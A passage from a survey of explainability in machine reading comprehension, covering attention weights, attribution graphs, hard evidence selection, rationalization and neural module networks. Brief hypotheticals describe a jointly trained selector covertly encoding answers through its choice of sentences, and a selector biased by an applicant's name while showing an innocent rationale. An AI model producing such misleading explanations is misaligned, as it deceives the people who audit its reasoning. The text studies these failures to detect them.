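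Jain and Wallace then kept the trained model and changed only the attention weights. For one negative film review, the original weights were highest on "waste". They found other weights that were highest on "was" and left the output at 0.01, where 0 means certainly negative. Across their datasets, they could often make the weights almost as different from the originals as possible without noticeably changing the output. They argued that a heat map of the weights is misleading if completely different weights would have produced the same prediction.

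In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that no model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text, but a trained model has to use the same parameters to compute its attention weights for every text. A fair test would need another complete model that made the same predictions with different attention weights.

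So they trained a model, and on film reviews its attention was clearly different from the original's, while its F1 was 0.906 compared with 0.902. Alternative attention did exist, then, but the difference was less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found, which supports the objection that Jain and Wallace's search had too much freedom.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They gave different sets of weights to a simple network that processed each word without its context. In detecting diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, the network reached an F1 of 0.753 with the original model's weights, 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently, and 0.404 when every word had the same weight. The original weights were not arbitrary, but on records about anaemia the alternative weights worked just as well.

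Some of Jain and Wallace's tests were uninformative. On one set of news articles, a model that gave every word equal attention had an F1 of 0.960, almost the same as the 0.964 with trained attention. If a model doesn't need attention for a task, changing the attention weights is bound to have little effect.

Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that alternative weights do not make the original ones irrelevant. A nurse who took the right dose from one leaflet still relied on that leaflet, even if another gives the same dose. But their experiments do not establish that the highlighted words led to the prediction, and they acknowledge that this question remains largely open. They tested only tasks with two possible answers and left question answering to future work. The disagreement is partly about what attention weights are for, since Wiegreffe and Pinter think the weights can still serve as plausible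 explanations.

A modern language model has many attention layers, each with several sets of weights, so there is no longer one obvious heat map to show. Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged all the weights and compared the result with ContextCite. The average did almost as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies why models use words they have been told to avoid, found almost identical attention to the forbidden word when the model failed (0.011) and when it succeeded (0.012). Attention shows where information can travel, but a model may use that information in different ways.

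Researchers in legal prediction still offer attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which statutes apply to a case and presents the sentences with the most attention as its reasons. The paper repeats Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of this practice, but it also checks whether predictions change when those sentences are missing. That check is more useful than the attention scores, and anyone could run it without looking at attention.

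### Tracing the steps inside

None of these methods would directly show a reader identifying Bill Watts before looking for his birth date. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI company Anthropic, describes a method intended to reveal such steps. A single number inside a language model rarely has a meaning that people can name, so the researchers train a substitute, built from units called features, for some of the model's components. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas.

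The researchers run one prompt through the substitute and record which features are active. They calculate how strongly each feature affects later ones and the output, and draw the main connections as an attribution graph. Because the graph describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they suppress or replace features in the original and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

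*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph included an intermediate step representing Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer became Sacramento. This is much better evidence of a two-step process than a correct answer or a highlighted "Dallas". The graph also contained a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a shortcut alongside the two steps.

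In another example, the researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The graph showed features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested a different symptom. A doctor could find it useful to know that the model's suggestion depended on pre-eclampsia, and a list of influential words would not have shown this.

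Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, a graph leaves out much of what the model did, and researchers have to group and name the features by hand. A hospital can't limit itself to cases where the method works, so at that rate it would lack even this partial explanation for most answers.

Reading comprehension poses a further difficulty because attention carries information from the passage to the answer, and the method takes the model's attention weights as given without explaining how the model computed them. For the Watts question, a graph might show that the birth date came from the sentence about Bill without showing why the model attended to that sentence instead of one about another wrestler. The Dallas question avoids much of this problem because the model answers it from parametric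 memory.

### Concepts the model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a newer Anthropic method that looks for concepts instead of complete paths. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens identifies concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize" by measuring how patterns of internal activity affect later output, averaged over many contexts. The researchers call the resulting set of patterns the J-space.

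The post *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, which summarises the researchers' main findings, reports that once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities. The patterns therefore seem to contribute to those abilities and are not merely a by-product. Much of the discussion, including Dehaene and Naccache's (2026) commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, has concerned the paper's comparison with theories of human consciousness. The method's use for checking an answer doesn't depend on that comparison.

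For the Watts question, the lens might show "Bill Watts" active before the model writes the date. A tester could then swap it for another man named in the passage and see whether the model gives that man's birth date. If the model does, that would be good evidence that it had used the connecting fact.

Finding no relevant concept in the J-space would be harder to interpret. According to the same summary, the J-space plays no part in much of what a model does, including recalling simple facts. A model might therefore copy a dose from a leaflet without any relevant concept appearing in the J-space. The lens also relies on average effects over many contexts, so an active concept may not have influenced this particular answer. Only a replacement test on the same question would show whether it did.

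### What a clinician or judge could be shown

The most defensible evidence to show either of them is the result of actually removing a sentence: "Without this sentence, the answer changes from 200 mg to 400 mg." This describes the case in front of them, and another person can repeat the test. A ContextCite score is a good way to find the sentence, but someone should then remove that sentence on its own, because the score comes from a simplified model of many different removals.

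If removing the stray address changes the answer, that could be enough for the applicant whom the council refused to win a review. The judge still couldn't conclude that the reader had applied the two-year rule correctly to the other evidence, and the nurse would still have to check the dose against her patient's age herself.

Neither the judge nor the pharmacist should be given gradient or attention heat maps as reasons. People will tend to assume that the model reasoned as they would have, as Ghassemi and colleagues warned about chest X-rays. Attribution graphs come closer to the reasons a judge would want, because they can include an intermediate step and researchers can test them. But a judge would have to trust specialists' names for the features and their choice of what to leave out, and the method may well have found nothing useful in that case. For now, these graphs are better suited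 to people like the pharmacist, who has time to investigate a suspected fault.

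## How do systems that select the evidence before answering work?

People building a new reader can restrict what it may use, so that they don't have to recover its reasons afterwards. One way is to split the reader into a selector, which picks a few sentences from the passage, and an answering part, which receives only the question and those sentences. Researchers call this hard selection. For the Watts question, the selector should pass on the sentence about Erik's parentage and the one with Bill's birth date. The answering part could still make other mistakes, but it could not copy a date from a third sentence.

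Most early reading models for HotpotQA returned supporting facts, but they did not select those facts before answering, so their answers could come from anywhere in the text.

### Supporting facts predicted alongside the answer

Yang and colleagues published HotpotQA together with a one-stage reader. A shared network turns the words of all ten paragraphs into lists of numbers, and one output layer uses them to find the answer. Another layer takes the numbers for the first and last words of each sentence and computes the probability that the sentence is a supporting fact. Training on both tasks raised the answer F1 from 56.2 to 58.3, so learning to mark supporting facts helps a reader answer.

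*Answering while Summarizing* (Nishida, Nishida and colleagues, 2019) improved the marking of evidence with the Query Focused Extractor (QFE). QFE picks sentences one at a time, taking into account the sentences it has already picked and which parts of the question they cover. The Watts question never names Bill, but once QFE has picked the sentence that names him as Erik's father, it has a better chance of finding the one with his birth date. QFE reached an evidence F1 of 84.5 on HotpotQA's test questions, compared with 64.5 for the original reader.

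The answering layer still received the whole passage, with the evidence scores only as a guide. When the researchers restricted its answers to the extracted sentences, its answer F1 fell from 68.7 to 63.6, although the marked facts contain almost all the correct answers. For some of its correct answers, the ordinary version probably relied on sentences that it did not return as evidence.

Other researchers built graphs that link the people, places and things in the text. *Dynamically Fused Graph Network for Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) describes a reader, DFGN, that predicts which part of such a graph matters at each step, and claims that it can produce "reliable and explainable reasoning chains". For the Watts question, the chain could show a link from Erik to Bill. But DFGN combines the graph with information about individual words in the text, so its answer doesn't have to depend on the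 link shown.

*Hierarchical Graph Network for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2019) describes a graph with several levels of detail, whose contents are used for separate tasks. It also mentions a rival reader whose designers argued that multi-hop questions may not need an entity graph. The rival later scored slightly higher on HotpotQA answers (81.3 F1 against 79.4). If a reader can do as well without a graph, a path through the graph is weak evidence of how a graph-based reader found its answer.

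A graph can still be useful for selecting evidence. *Fine-tuning Multi-hop Question Answering with Hierarchical Graph Network* (Xiong, 2020) uses one to choose supporting sentences, joins them into a single paragraph, and has a language model find the answer there.

### Facts that a reader uses but does not show

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, examined the output of two one-stage readers by hand. They found "silent facts", which a reader used but did not show, and "unused facts", which it showed but which were unrelated to its answer. For one of the readers, 11.6 percent of the answers were not in the sentences it returned as support.

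Select & Forget first predicts the relevant sentences, then sets the numbers for all the others to zero before looking for the answer. This reduced the share of answers outside the returned sentences to 1.5 percent, but the answer F1 fell from 63.8 to 60.0.

To check whether the returned sentences mattered, Schuff and colleagues deleted up to four of them and counted how many answers changed. They did the same with sentences that the reader had not returned, and combined the two shares:

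score = share changed by deleting returned sentences ÷ (1 + share changed by deleting others)

| | Original reader | Select & Forget |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by deleting returned sentences | 77.1% | 86.1% |
| Answers changed by deleting others | 16.4% | 13.9% |
| Score | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The 13.9 percent is surprising because these deletions removed only sentences that Select & Forget had supposedly discarded. Deleting them may have changed which sentences it selected. Discarded sentences may also still affect the answer, because the network computes the numbers for each sentence from the whole passage before it sets any of them to zero. The numbers for a sentence it keeps can therefore carry information from one it drops. To prevent this, the answering part has to read the selected sentences again as plain text, without the rest of the passage.

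### Ratings predicted from a few words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, had already built a system that worked this way. It predicted how many stars a reviewer gave a beer for its appearance, smell or feel in the mouth. A selector chose some words from the review, and a separate network predicted the rating from those words alone. For a five-star appearance rating, the selector might choose "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

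Nobody told the system which words to choose. The two networks learned together to reduce a single cost:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ · (words selected) + λ₂ · (switches between selected and unselected words)

The first term rewards selections from which the second network can predict the rating. The λ₁ term keeps the selections short, and the λ₂ term favours whole phrases over scattered words. There are too many possible selections to try them all, so the training procedure samples a few for each review and makes those with lower loss more likely.

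Lei and colleagues tested the system on about 1,000 reviews in which people had labelled the topic of each sentence. When it predicted ratings for appearance, 96.3 percent of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6 percent of the words selected using attention weights. When it predicted all the ratings together, it was nearly as accurate with a few words as with the full review.

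The cost function, however, favours any words that predict the rating, whether or not they are a good reason for it. A beer that gets a high rating for one quality usually gets high ratings for the others, so praise for its smell helps to predict the rating for its appearance. The researchers therefore trained on reviews in which the ratings were less closely related.

### From words to sentences

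*Evidence Sentence Extraction for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) selects evidence for multiple-choice questions, for which datasets rarely mark it. Its rough labels come from a rule that picks a few sentences to cover as many useful words as possible. A word counts 1 if it appears in the correct option and 0.1 if it appears only in the question. A language model then learned to predict these labels, aided by hints such as that neighbouring sentences tend to share a label. A separate reading model received only the top five sentences for MultiRC, or the top three for RACE, a set of school exams.

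| Text given to the reader | MultiRC, F1 | RACE, percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whole passage | 68.7 | 56.8 |
| Random sentences | 65.3 | 49.9 |
| Selected sentences | 70.5 | 58.9 |

The reader did at least as well with the selected sentences as with the whole passage. The gain on RACE is doubtful, because the published score for the same reader with the whole passage is 59.0. On MultiRC, the reader did almost as well with random sentences, and accepting every answer option scores 61.0, so the reader evidently doesn't depend much on being given the right sentences.

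In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), Jain and Wallace joined Wiegreffe and Pinter, their opponents in the dispute over attention, to propose a simpler way to train such systems. Their method, FRESH, begins with an ordinary model that is given the whole text. An importance measure, such as attention or gradients, picks out the words that seem to influence that model's predictions, and a selector learns to pick similar words. A new model then learns to predict from the selected words alone. Because this new model makes the final predictions, it doesn't matter if attention misrepresents the original one.

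### A reader that can decline to answer

A reader that must always answer will guess when the selector misses something. In 2021, some of QFE's designers built a hard-selection reader that can return "cannot answer" instead. On a HotpotQA question, the system of Nishida and colleagues works as follows:

1. A ranking model scores the paragraphs and keeps the three most promising pairs.
2. For each pair, the selector, which is based on BERT, reads the question and all the sentences together and gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1.
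3. The selector passes on every sentence that scores above a cut-off.
4. The answering part, a separate BERT model, reads the question and those sentences. It returns yes, no, a stretch of text or "cannot answer".
5. If the result is "cannot answer", the selector adds the highest-scoring sentence it has left, and the answering part tries again. This can continue until there are five sentences.
6. The system chooses among the results for the three pairs. It favours pairs that the ranking model scored highly and results for which "cannot answer" was unlikely.

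Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, and the selector gives 0.9 to the sentence with Bill Watts's birth date but only 0.4 to the one about Erik's parentage. The answering part first receives only the sentence with the birth date. That sentence doesn't show that Bill is Erik's father, so the answering part should return "cannot answer". The selector then adds the other sentence, and the answering part can return "May 5, 1939". A reader without the "cannot answer" option might have returned the date from the first sentence alone, and its score would have been the same.

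To teach the system when to decline, Nishida and colleagues changed the correct answer to "cannot answer" during training whenever the selector left out a supporting fact. They also made an unanswerable version of each question by replacing one of its two paragraphs with a similar but unhelpful one.

### Training through an all-or-nothing choice

The selector and the answering part first train separately, with the marked supporting facts as a guide, and then together. Joint training is difficult because the selector either passes on a sentence or doesn't. Neural networks learn by small adjustments, but slightly raising a sentence's score usually doesn't change what the answering part receives, so the resulting answer doesn't show whether a higher score would have helped.

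Nishida and colleagues use a method called the Gumbel-softmax estimator, which researchers also use to train systems like the beer-review one, as *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes. For a sentence with score p, the procedure draws two random numbers, g and g′, from a fixed distribution and computes

s = log(p / (1 − p)) + g − g′

It selects the sentence if s is above zero, which happens with probability p. It also computes a smooth version of the choice:

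z = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/τ))

Here τ controls how sharply z changes, and the researchers set it to 0.5. If p is 0.8 and g − g′ is −0.4, then s is about 0.99 and z about 0.88. The answering part receives the complete sentence, as if z were 1. When the procedure adjusts the selector, it uses z as the choice instead, because z changes slightly with p. This gives an approximate but usually usable direction for improvement.

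The number of possible selections is another obstacle. The probability of the correct answer A to a question Q about a passage P is a sum over every set of sentences R that the selector might choose:

p(A | P, Q) = Σ p(R | P, Q) · p(A | R, Q)

With 20 sentences, there are more than a million sets. A rule called Jensen's inequality provides a substitute that is easier to estimate:

−log Σ p(R | P, Q) · p(A | R, Q) ≤ −Σ p(R | P, Q) · log p(A | R, Q)

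Training should make the left side small. The right side is never smaller than the left, so reducing it lowers the maximum value the left can take. The right side is also an average over selections, which the procedure can estimate from one random selection at a time.

The substitute penalizes bad selections more heavily. Suppose the selector is equally likely to choose either of two sets, and the answering part gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 with one and 0.1 with the other. The left side is −log 0.5, or 0.69, while the right side is 1.20. Most of the 1.20 comes from the poor set, so training strongly pushes the selector to make that set less likely.

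Two other terms stabilize training. One rewards the selector for choosing the marked facts, and the other applies when the selector scores a chosen sentence above every sentence that contains the answer. When Nishida and colleagues left out joint training, the answer F1 in their test with missing evidence fell from 83.3 to 69.9.

### When evidence is missing

For that test, they gave the system ten paragraphs that an automatic search had found for each question. If the search had missed one of the two necessary paragraphs, the correct response was "cannot answer". They compared the hard-selection reader with a one-stage reader that used the same version of BERT and could also decline. The hard-selection reader's answer F1 was 83.3, and the one-stage reader's was 79.2. The table shows how often each declined.

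| Marked facts missing from the text | Questions | Hard selection | One-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,089 | 25.3% | 13.3% |
| One | 3,418 | 92.8% | 80.0% |
| Two | 1,504 | 96.8% | 94.8% |
| Three or more | 374 | 98.4% | 96.8% |

Hard selection helped most when one fact was missing, which is when a shortcut is easiest to take. For example, the text may still include Bill's birth date but not the sentence identifying him as Erik's father. The one-stage reader answered a fifth of these questions anyway, compared with 7 percent for the hard-selection reader.

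The overall scores are less impressive than they look, because about 72 percent of the questions lacked a needed fact, and a program that declined every question would have had an F1 of about 72. This mix also favoured hard selection, which declined more often. It led to about 470 more correct refusals, mostly where one fact was missing, and about 250 more unnecessary ones. If only a quarter of the texts had lacked a fact, the extra unnecessary refusals would have outnumbered the extra correct ones.

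Some of the difference may also come from the readers' cut-offs for declining to answer, which the researchers chose separately to maximise each reader's answer F1. A one-stage reader with a stricter cut-off would also have declined more often. A fairer test would set the cut-offs so that both readers unnecessarily declined the same number of questions, then compare how many unsupported answers each gave.

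For the nurse with the drug leaflet, an unnecessary refusal may be acceptable, because she can look up the dose herself. But the option to decline doesn't protect her from every omission. If the selector passes on the children's dose without the exception for kidney disease, the text appears to answer her question completely, and nothing in it would lead the answering part to decline. Training on missing supporting facts teaches the answering part to detect visible gaps in the evidence, which an overlooked exception doesn't leave.

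### What hard selection costs

In the standard HotpotQA setting, where the text always contains the necessary facts, Nishida and colleagues found almost no loss in accuracy.

| | Hard selection | One-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Answer F1 | 72.9 | 72.8 |
| Supporting-fact F1 | 79.8 | 85.0 |
| Supporting-fact precision | 76.0 | 87.3 |
| Supporting-fact recall | 89.1 | 85.7 |

This is better evidence than a comparison with other published systems, because both readers used the same version of BERT and the same ranking model. It supports Rudin's view that people should not assume an interpretable system will be less accurate, at least for the half of this system that she might call interpretable. On the public leaderboard, which uses separate test questions, the hard-selection reader had an answer F1 of 72.5. Several other systems scored higher, up to 81.3, but most used larger pretrained models.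 One with the same size of BERT scored 73.6.

The earlier attempts lost about four or five points of answer F1. Poor selection probably causes such losses, since restricting the text can also help. Yang and colleagues' reader had an answer F1 of 67.0 when given only the marked facts, compared with 58.3 when given the full text. Nishida and colleagues chose the selector's cut-off to suit the answers, which reduced the risk of leaving out a necessary sentence. The selector then passed on more of the marked facts but also more unmarked sentences.

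The drawback was therefore a longer rationale that agreed less well with the annotators' choices, though some of the extra sentences were useful. The answer to one question is the sequel to a game that U.S. Gold published in 1992. The annotators marked a sentence about the game *Flashback* and one about *Fade to Black*, but not the sentence that says *Fade to Black* is its sequel. The selector included that sentence, which lowered its supporting-fact score even though a person checking the answer would need it.

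### What the selected sentences do not explain

Nishida and colleagues call hard selection faithful because the answering part uses only the extracted sentences. This guarantee, which one-stage readers lack, covers only the answering part. The final choice among the three pairs of paragraphs depends partly on the ranking model, which reads whole paragraphs, including sentences left out of the rationale.

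The selector also reads more than it passes on, and its reasons for choosing a sentence are hidden. Suppose the council's reader uses hard selection, and its selector has learned to pass on sentences about gaps in tenancy when an applicant has a foreign-sounding name, and sentences about paid rent when she doesn't. The answering part receives the sentence about the gap, but not the name, and returns "no". The displayed sentence did produce that answer, but if the applicant had a different name, the selector would have passed on a different sentence and she might have been accepted.

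A selection can also give away the answer. When Wang and colleagues gave their RACE reader only the sentences chosen by the rule that used the correct option, it answered 72.8 percent of questions correctly, compared with 56.8 percent when it was given the whole passage. All of those sentences were already in the passage. Removing distracting text may have helped, but the rule also favoured sentences that shared words with the correct option, so part of the decision was in effect made during selection.

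If the two parts are trained together, the selection could even become a code. For yes/no questions, the selector could work out the answer itself, then pass on the file's first sentence for "yes" and its last for "no". The answering part would only have to learn the code, and its answers could be perfectly accurate. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) raised this kind of objection to joint training. Jaakkola, who had helped design the beer-review system, was a co-author.

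Yu and colleagues proposed adding an opposing model that tries to predict the answer from the words left out. Training penalises the selector if this model succeeds, which discourages the selector from signalling the answer through a code while leaving out the real evidence. They also had the selector predict the answer explicitly and use that prediction when choosing words. This should produce better evidence, but it makes the selector's own decision more important, and the displayed words may support an answer that the selector had already reached for another reason.

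FRESH avoids joint training, so the answering model can't influence the selector to develop a code, but it could still learn any pattern in the selections. Nishida and colleagues had another safeguard, the training term that rewards the selector for choosing the facts that people marked. Removing this term from joint training lowered the supporting-fact F1 in the test with missing evidence from 43.2 to 29.8, but the answer F1 only from 83.3 to 77.0. This suggests that rewarding accurate answers alone does little to make the selector choose evidence that people would recognise. It doesn't prove that the parts had developed a code, especially since always declining to answer scores about 72.

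In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021), Jacovi and Goldberg argued that the word "faithful" had become too weak. People who see a highlighted sentence tend to assume that the system chose it as evidence and then reasoned from it much as they would. A hard-selection system can meet the technical definition of "faithful" even if both assumptions are false. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted an explanation to identify accurately what caused the answer and to mean what readers will take it to mean.

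The rationale also doesn't show how the answering part used it. The answering part may receive both Watts sentences and still ignore the one about Erik's parentage. The "cannot answer" option discourages this but doesn't rule it out. The selector missed at least one marked fact in 837 of the 2,089 questions with complete evidence, and the answering part still answered 58 percent of those 837.

Nishida and colleagues found that many answers had enough support even though the selector had missed a fact. One question asks who wrote the novel behind *The Stand*, a 1994 miniseries in which the award-winning actor Gary Sinise appeared. The selector missed the sentence about his awards, but the question can be answered without it. So a missing fact doesn't always mean the system took a shortcut, and someone has to examine the individual question to find out.

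Hard selection does make such an examination easier. A tester can edit the selected sentences, for example to say that Erik is Bill's nephew, and give them directly to the answering part to see whether its answer changes. To examine the selector, she can change only the applicant's name in the file and see whether it picks different sentences.

### Learning to select without annotations

Marking supporting facts is slow and expensive, and few hospitals or councils would have marked documents of their own. *Explainable Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Han, Jang and Kim, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a selector trained without such markings. The selector uses the pretrained language model ELECTRA and picks two or three sentences one after another, much as QFE does.

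During training, the system tries several sets of sentences and answers the question from each. It compares these answers with the correct one and with the answer it gives from the whole text. If the best set leads to a similar answer, with an F1 above 0.5, training makes the system more likely to select those sentences. Otherwise, training makes it more likely to select the sentences outside the set.

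On HotpotQA, the chosen sentences had an F1 of 67.2 against the marked facts, compared with 52.9 without this extra training signal. Training on the marked facts raised the evidence F1 to 80.7 but hardly affected the answer F1, which was 60.2 without annotations and 61.1 with them. On MuSiQue, a dataset of harder multi-hop questions, the evidence F1 was only 35.4.

The system forms a summary from a weighted mixture of all the sentences and then uses it to search every document for the answer, so it does not make a hard selection, despite the emphasis on rationales. To check how much this mattered, Han and colleagues ran the system again on only the sentences it had picked. The two sets of answers agreed with an F1 of 84.9, so most answers stayed the same, but some evidently depended on other text.

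The second run was as accurate as the first, at 60.2 F1. Anyone using this system on similar questions could therefore keep only the second answer, which would make it a hard-selection reader but would require an extra run.

The same change could be made to a general language model. Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to answer questions and name its evidence at the same time, as a one-stage reader does. They also used GPT-4o mini to judge how well the evidence supported the answers on HotpotQA. GPT-4o mini's evidence scored 92.4 out of 100, and the evidence from Han and colleagues' own system scored 87.5. These scores measure justification, since the judge was given only the answer and the evidence. A stricter arrangement would use one run of the model to quote sentences and a fresh run to answer from the quotations alone.

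Even in the fresh run, the model could fill gaps in the quotations with facts it learned in training, and hiding the rest of the passage can't prevent that. Before relying on this setup, a tester should check that the model answers with a false date when the quotations contain one, and that it declines to answer when they contain no date.

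## How do systems that break a question into steps work?

Hard selection controls which sentences the answering part receives, but doesn't show what it does with them. To make that visible, some researchers build systems that turn a question into a series of small steps, carry them out and return the result of the last one. Thayaparan and colleagues call such a series an operational explanation.

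### A program for finding the longest touchdown

DROP is a dataset of questions that require counting, comparing or arithmetic over a paragraph. One of its paragraphs describes an American football game between the Dallas Cowboys and the Detroit Lions. Players score five rushing touchdowns (running the ball in themselves) from 32, 20, 2, 3 and 1 yards. They also score two touchdowns from passes and two field goals.

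Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*, built a reader for such questions. A parser, itself a neural network, translates the question into a program made of modules, which are components with one job each. For "Which player scored the longest rushing TD?" the program is

span(relocate(find-max-num(find)))

It runs from the inside out:

1. "Find" takes the words "rushing TD" from the question and returns the matching places in the paragraph, the five runs.
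2. "Find-max-num" links each place to a number and returns the place with the largest one, the 32-yard run.
3. "Relocate" takes that place and moves to the detail the question asks for, the player who made the run.
4. "Span" turns the result into a stretch of text, "T.J. Duckett", which is the answer.

The question "How many rushing touchdowns were there?" becomes count(find), and the answer is 5. Another module, "filter", narrows a set of places in the text, for instance to those about the second quarter.

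The modules don't pass each other definite lists. "Find" gives every word in the paragraph a weight, and the weights add up to 1. "Count" looks for separate stretches of weight, so it should return 2 for the weights 0, 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0.4. It first computes an estimate m, which need not be a whole number, and then gives each count c from 0 to 9 a probability:

p(c) ∝ exp(−(c − m)² / 2v²), with v = 0.5

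If m is 4.8, the probability is about 0.73 for 5, 0.22 for 4 and 0.04 for 6.

Comparisons work similarly. In another paragraph, 15.3 percent of a city's people are aged 25 to 44 and 10.3 percent are 45 to 64, and the question asks which group is smaller. Suppose the network links the first group to 15.3 with probability 0.9 and to 10.3 with probability 0.1, and the second to 10.3 with probability 0.8 and to 15.3 with probability 0.2. The second group is then smaller with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the first with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The module weights the two groups' places in the text in these proportions, so "45 to 64" gets most of the weight.

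Soft outputs help with training because a slight change in any weight slightly changes the probability of the right answer. In principle, this lets the parser and the modules learn together from answers alone. But many wrong programs also give the right answer, so Gupta and colleagues used simple rules to supply programs for 10 percent of the training questions and intended outputs for the modules for 5 percent. They also rewarded modules for choosing numbers, dates and names close to the event in question. Without that reward, the F1 of one version fell from 73.1 to 57.3.

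On about a quarter of DROP, which the researchers chose to suit the modules, the reader's F1 was 77.4, compared with 76.5 for the best black box. It was better at comparing numbers (92.7 against 85.1) and worse at counting (55.7 against 61.6). On all of DROP, with a module added for sums, it scored 65.4 and the black box 72.8. Someone has to anticipate each kind of reasoning and build it in. "Who caught the most touchdown passes?", for example, needs a separate count for each player, and no module does that. *Teaching Neural Module Networks to Do Arithmetic* (2022) later extended the modules to sums of two or three numbers and reported a gain of 17.7 F1 points on a set of DROP questions that includes arithmetic.

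### When one module does another's work

Suppose "find" returned only the 32-yard run. "Find-max-num" would then have one number to choose from, and the answer would still be T.J. Duckett. The program would be misleading, because readers would think the system had found five runs and then compared them, when the comparison had happened inside "find", where nobody can see it. Training does little to prevent this, because it mostly rewards the final answer.

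Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether modules do what their names suggest. For 215 DROP questions, people marked the text that each module in the correct program should return. The researchers also annotated 536 examples from NLVR2, where the task is to decide whether a sentence is true of two photographs. They ran the correct program each time, so that a parsing mistake would not count against the modules.

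The result was clearest on photographs, where the network with the most flexible counting module was right 71.2 percent of the time, but its modules' outputs matched the human markings with an F1 of only 0.11 out of a possible 0.89. That counting module had access to the contents of the pictures, so it didn't have to rely on "find". In one example, "find" returned mostly meaningless probabilities, but "count" still gave the correct number, three.

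Three changes helped. The first was a simpler counting module that could use only the probabilities passed to it and the positions of the objects. The second was training "find" and "filter" beforehand on pictures with labelled objects. The third was hiding the rest of the sentence from each module. Before the sentence was hidden, a "find" module looking for llamas had apparently picked up a neighbouring word, looked for llamas that were eating, and found none. With all three changes, the F1 rose to 0.47 and accuracy fell to 68.7 percent.

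For DROP, Subramanian and colleagues scored each module by the weight it gave to the stretches of text that people had marked:

score = −Σ log(total weight on the words of one marked stretch)

The sum runs over the marked stretches, and lower is better. If there are two and the module gives each a weight of 0.5, the score is 1.39. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.01, nearly missing one, the score is 4.71. The best possible score rises with the number of marked stretches, and even a perfect "find" on the five rushing touchdowns would score 8.05, so scores are mainly useful for comparisons on the same questions.

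| Network | Answer F1 | Module score |
|---|---|---|
| No example programs, with a black-box module | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No example programs, without it | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Example programs | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Example programs and module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| Example programs, no sorting or comparing modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |

The black-box module, which could answer a question directly from the paragraph, raised the answer score, but the other modules performed their own steps less accurately. Training on example programs alone didn't make the modules faithful either. Training some modules on the outputs they should return improved faithfulness most, and on DROP it didn't reduce accuracy. Subramanian and colleagues report the 8.4 in the last row as a deterioration, which makes sense only in comparison with 6.5. They attribute it to "find" learning to sort when no module exists for sorting.

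Faithful modules can also help a network handle new kinds of question. A network trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested on minimums and "less than", had an F1 of 32.3 without extra supervision of its modules and 78.3 with it. A "find" module that returns all the touchdowns works equally well for questions about the longest and the shortest. On the photographs, however, the least faithful network tended to cope best with new kinds of sentence.

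### Asking simpler questions

When modules exchange lists of numbers, they can pass on more information than their names suggest. Systems that break a question into simpler questions, and whose parts exchange only words, have less opportunity to do this.

*Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (Min, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) introduces DecompRC, a system that breaks HotpotQA questions into simpler ones. To find which team the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic plays for, DecompRC first asks who that player was. A reading model that handles one paragraph at a time answers "Buddy Hield". DecompRC then asks which team Buddy Hield plays for, and the model answers "Sacramento Kings". The model isn't given the original question at the second step, so it can't use that question's wording as a shortcut.

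DecompRC makes sub-questions by cutting up the original question. A BERT model trained on only 400 examples marks where to cut. The system cuts each question in several ways, treating it, for instance, as a chain of two facts or as two conditions on the same person. It answers every version, and another BERT model picks the most promising result.

DecompRC scored 70.6 F1 on HotpotQA, compared with 67.1 for a BERT reader that did not decompose questions. The gap widened when the researchers changed the test. With new distracting paragraphs, DecompRC fell to 59.1 and BERT to 44.7. The researchers also reversed comparison questions, so that "Who was born earlier?" became "Who was born later?", and took the lower of the two scores for each pair. On this measure, DecompRC averaged 55.8 and BERT 19.3. BERT had evidently learned to answer many of these questions without making the comparison.

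Some questions can't be split into simpler ones. Answering "What country is the Selun located in?" takes two facts, that this mountain is in the canton of St. Gallen and that St. Gallen is in Switzerland, but the wording contains only one question. In other cases, the first step has several right answers, and only the second step would show which one the question is about.

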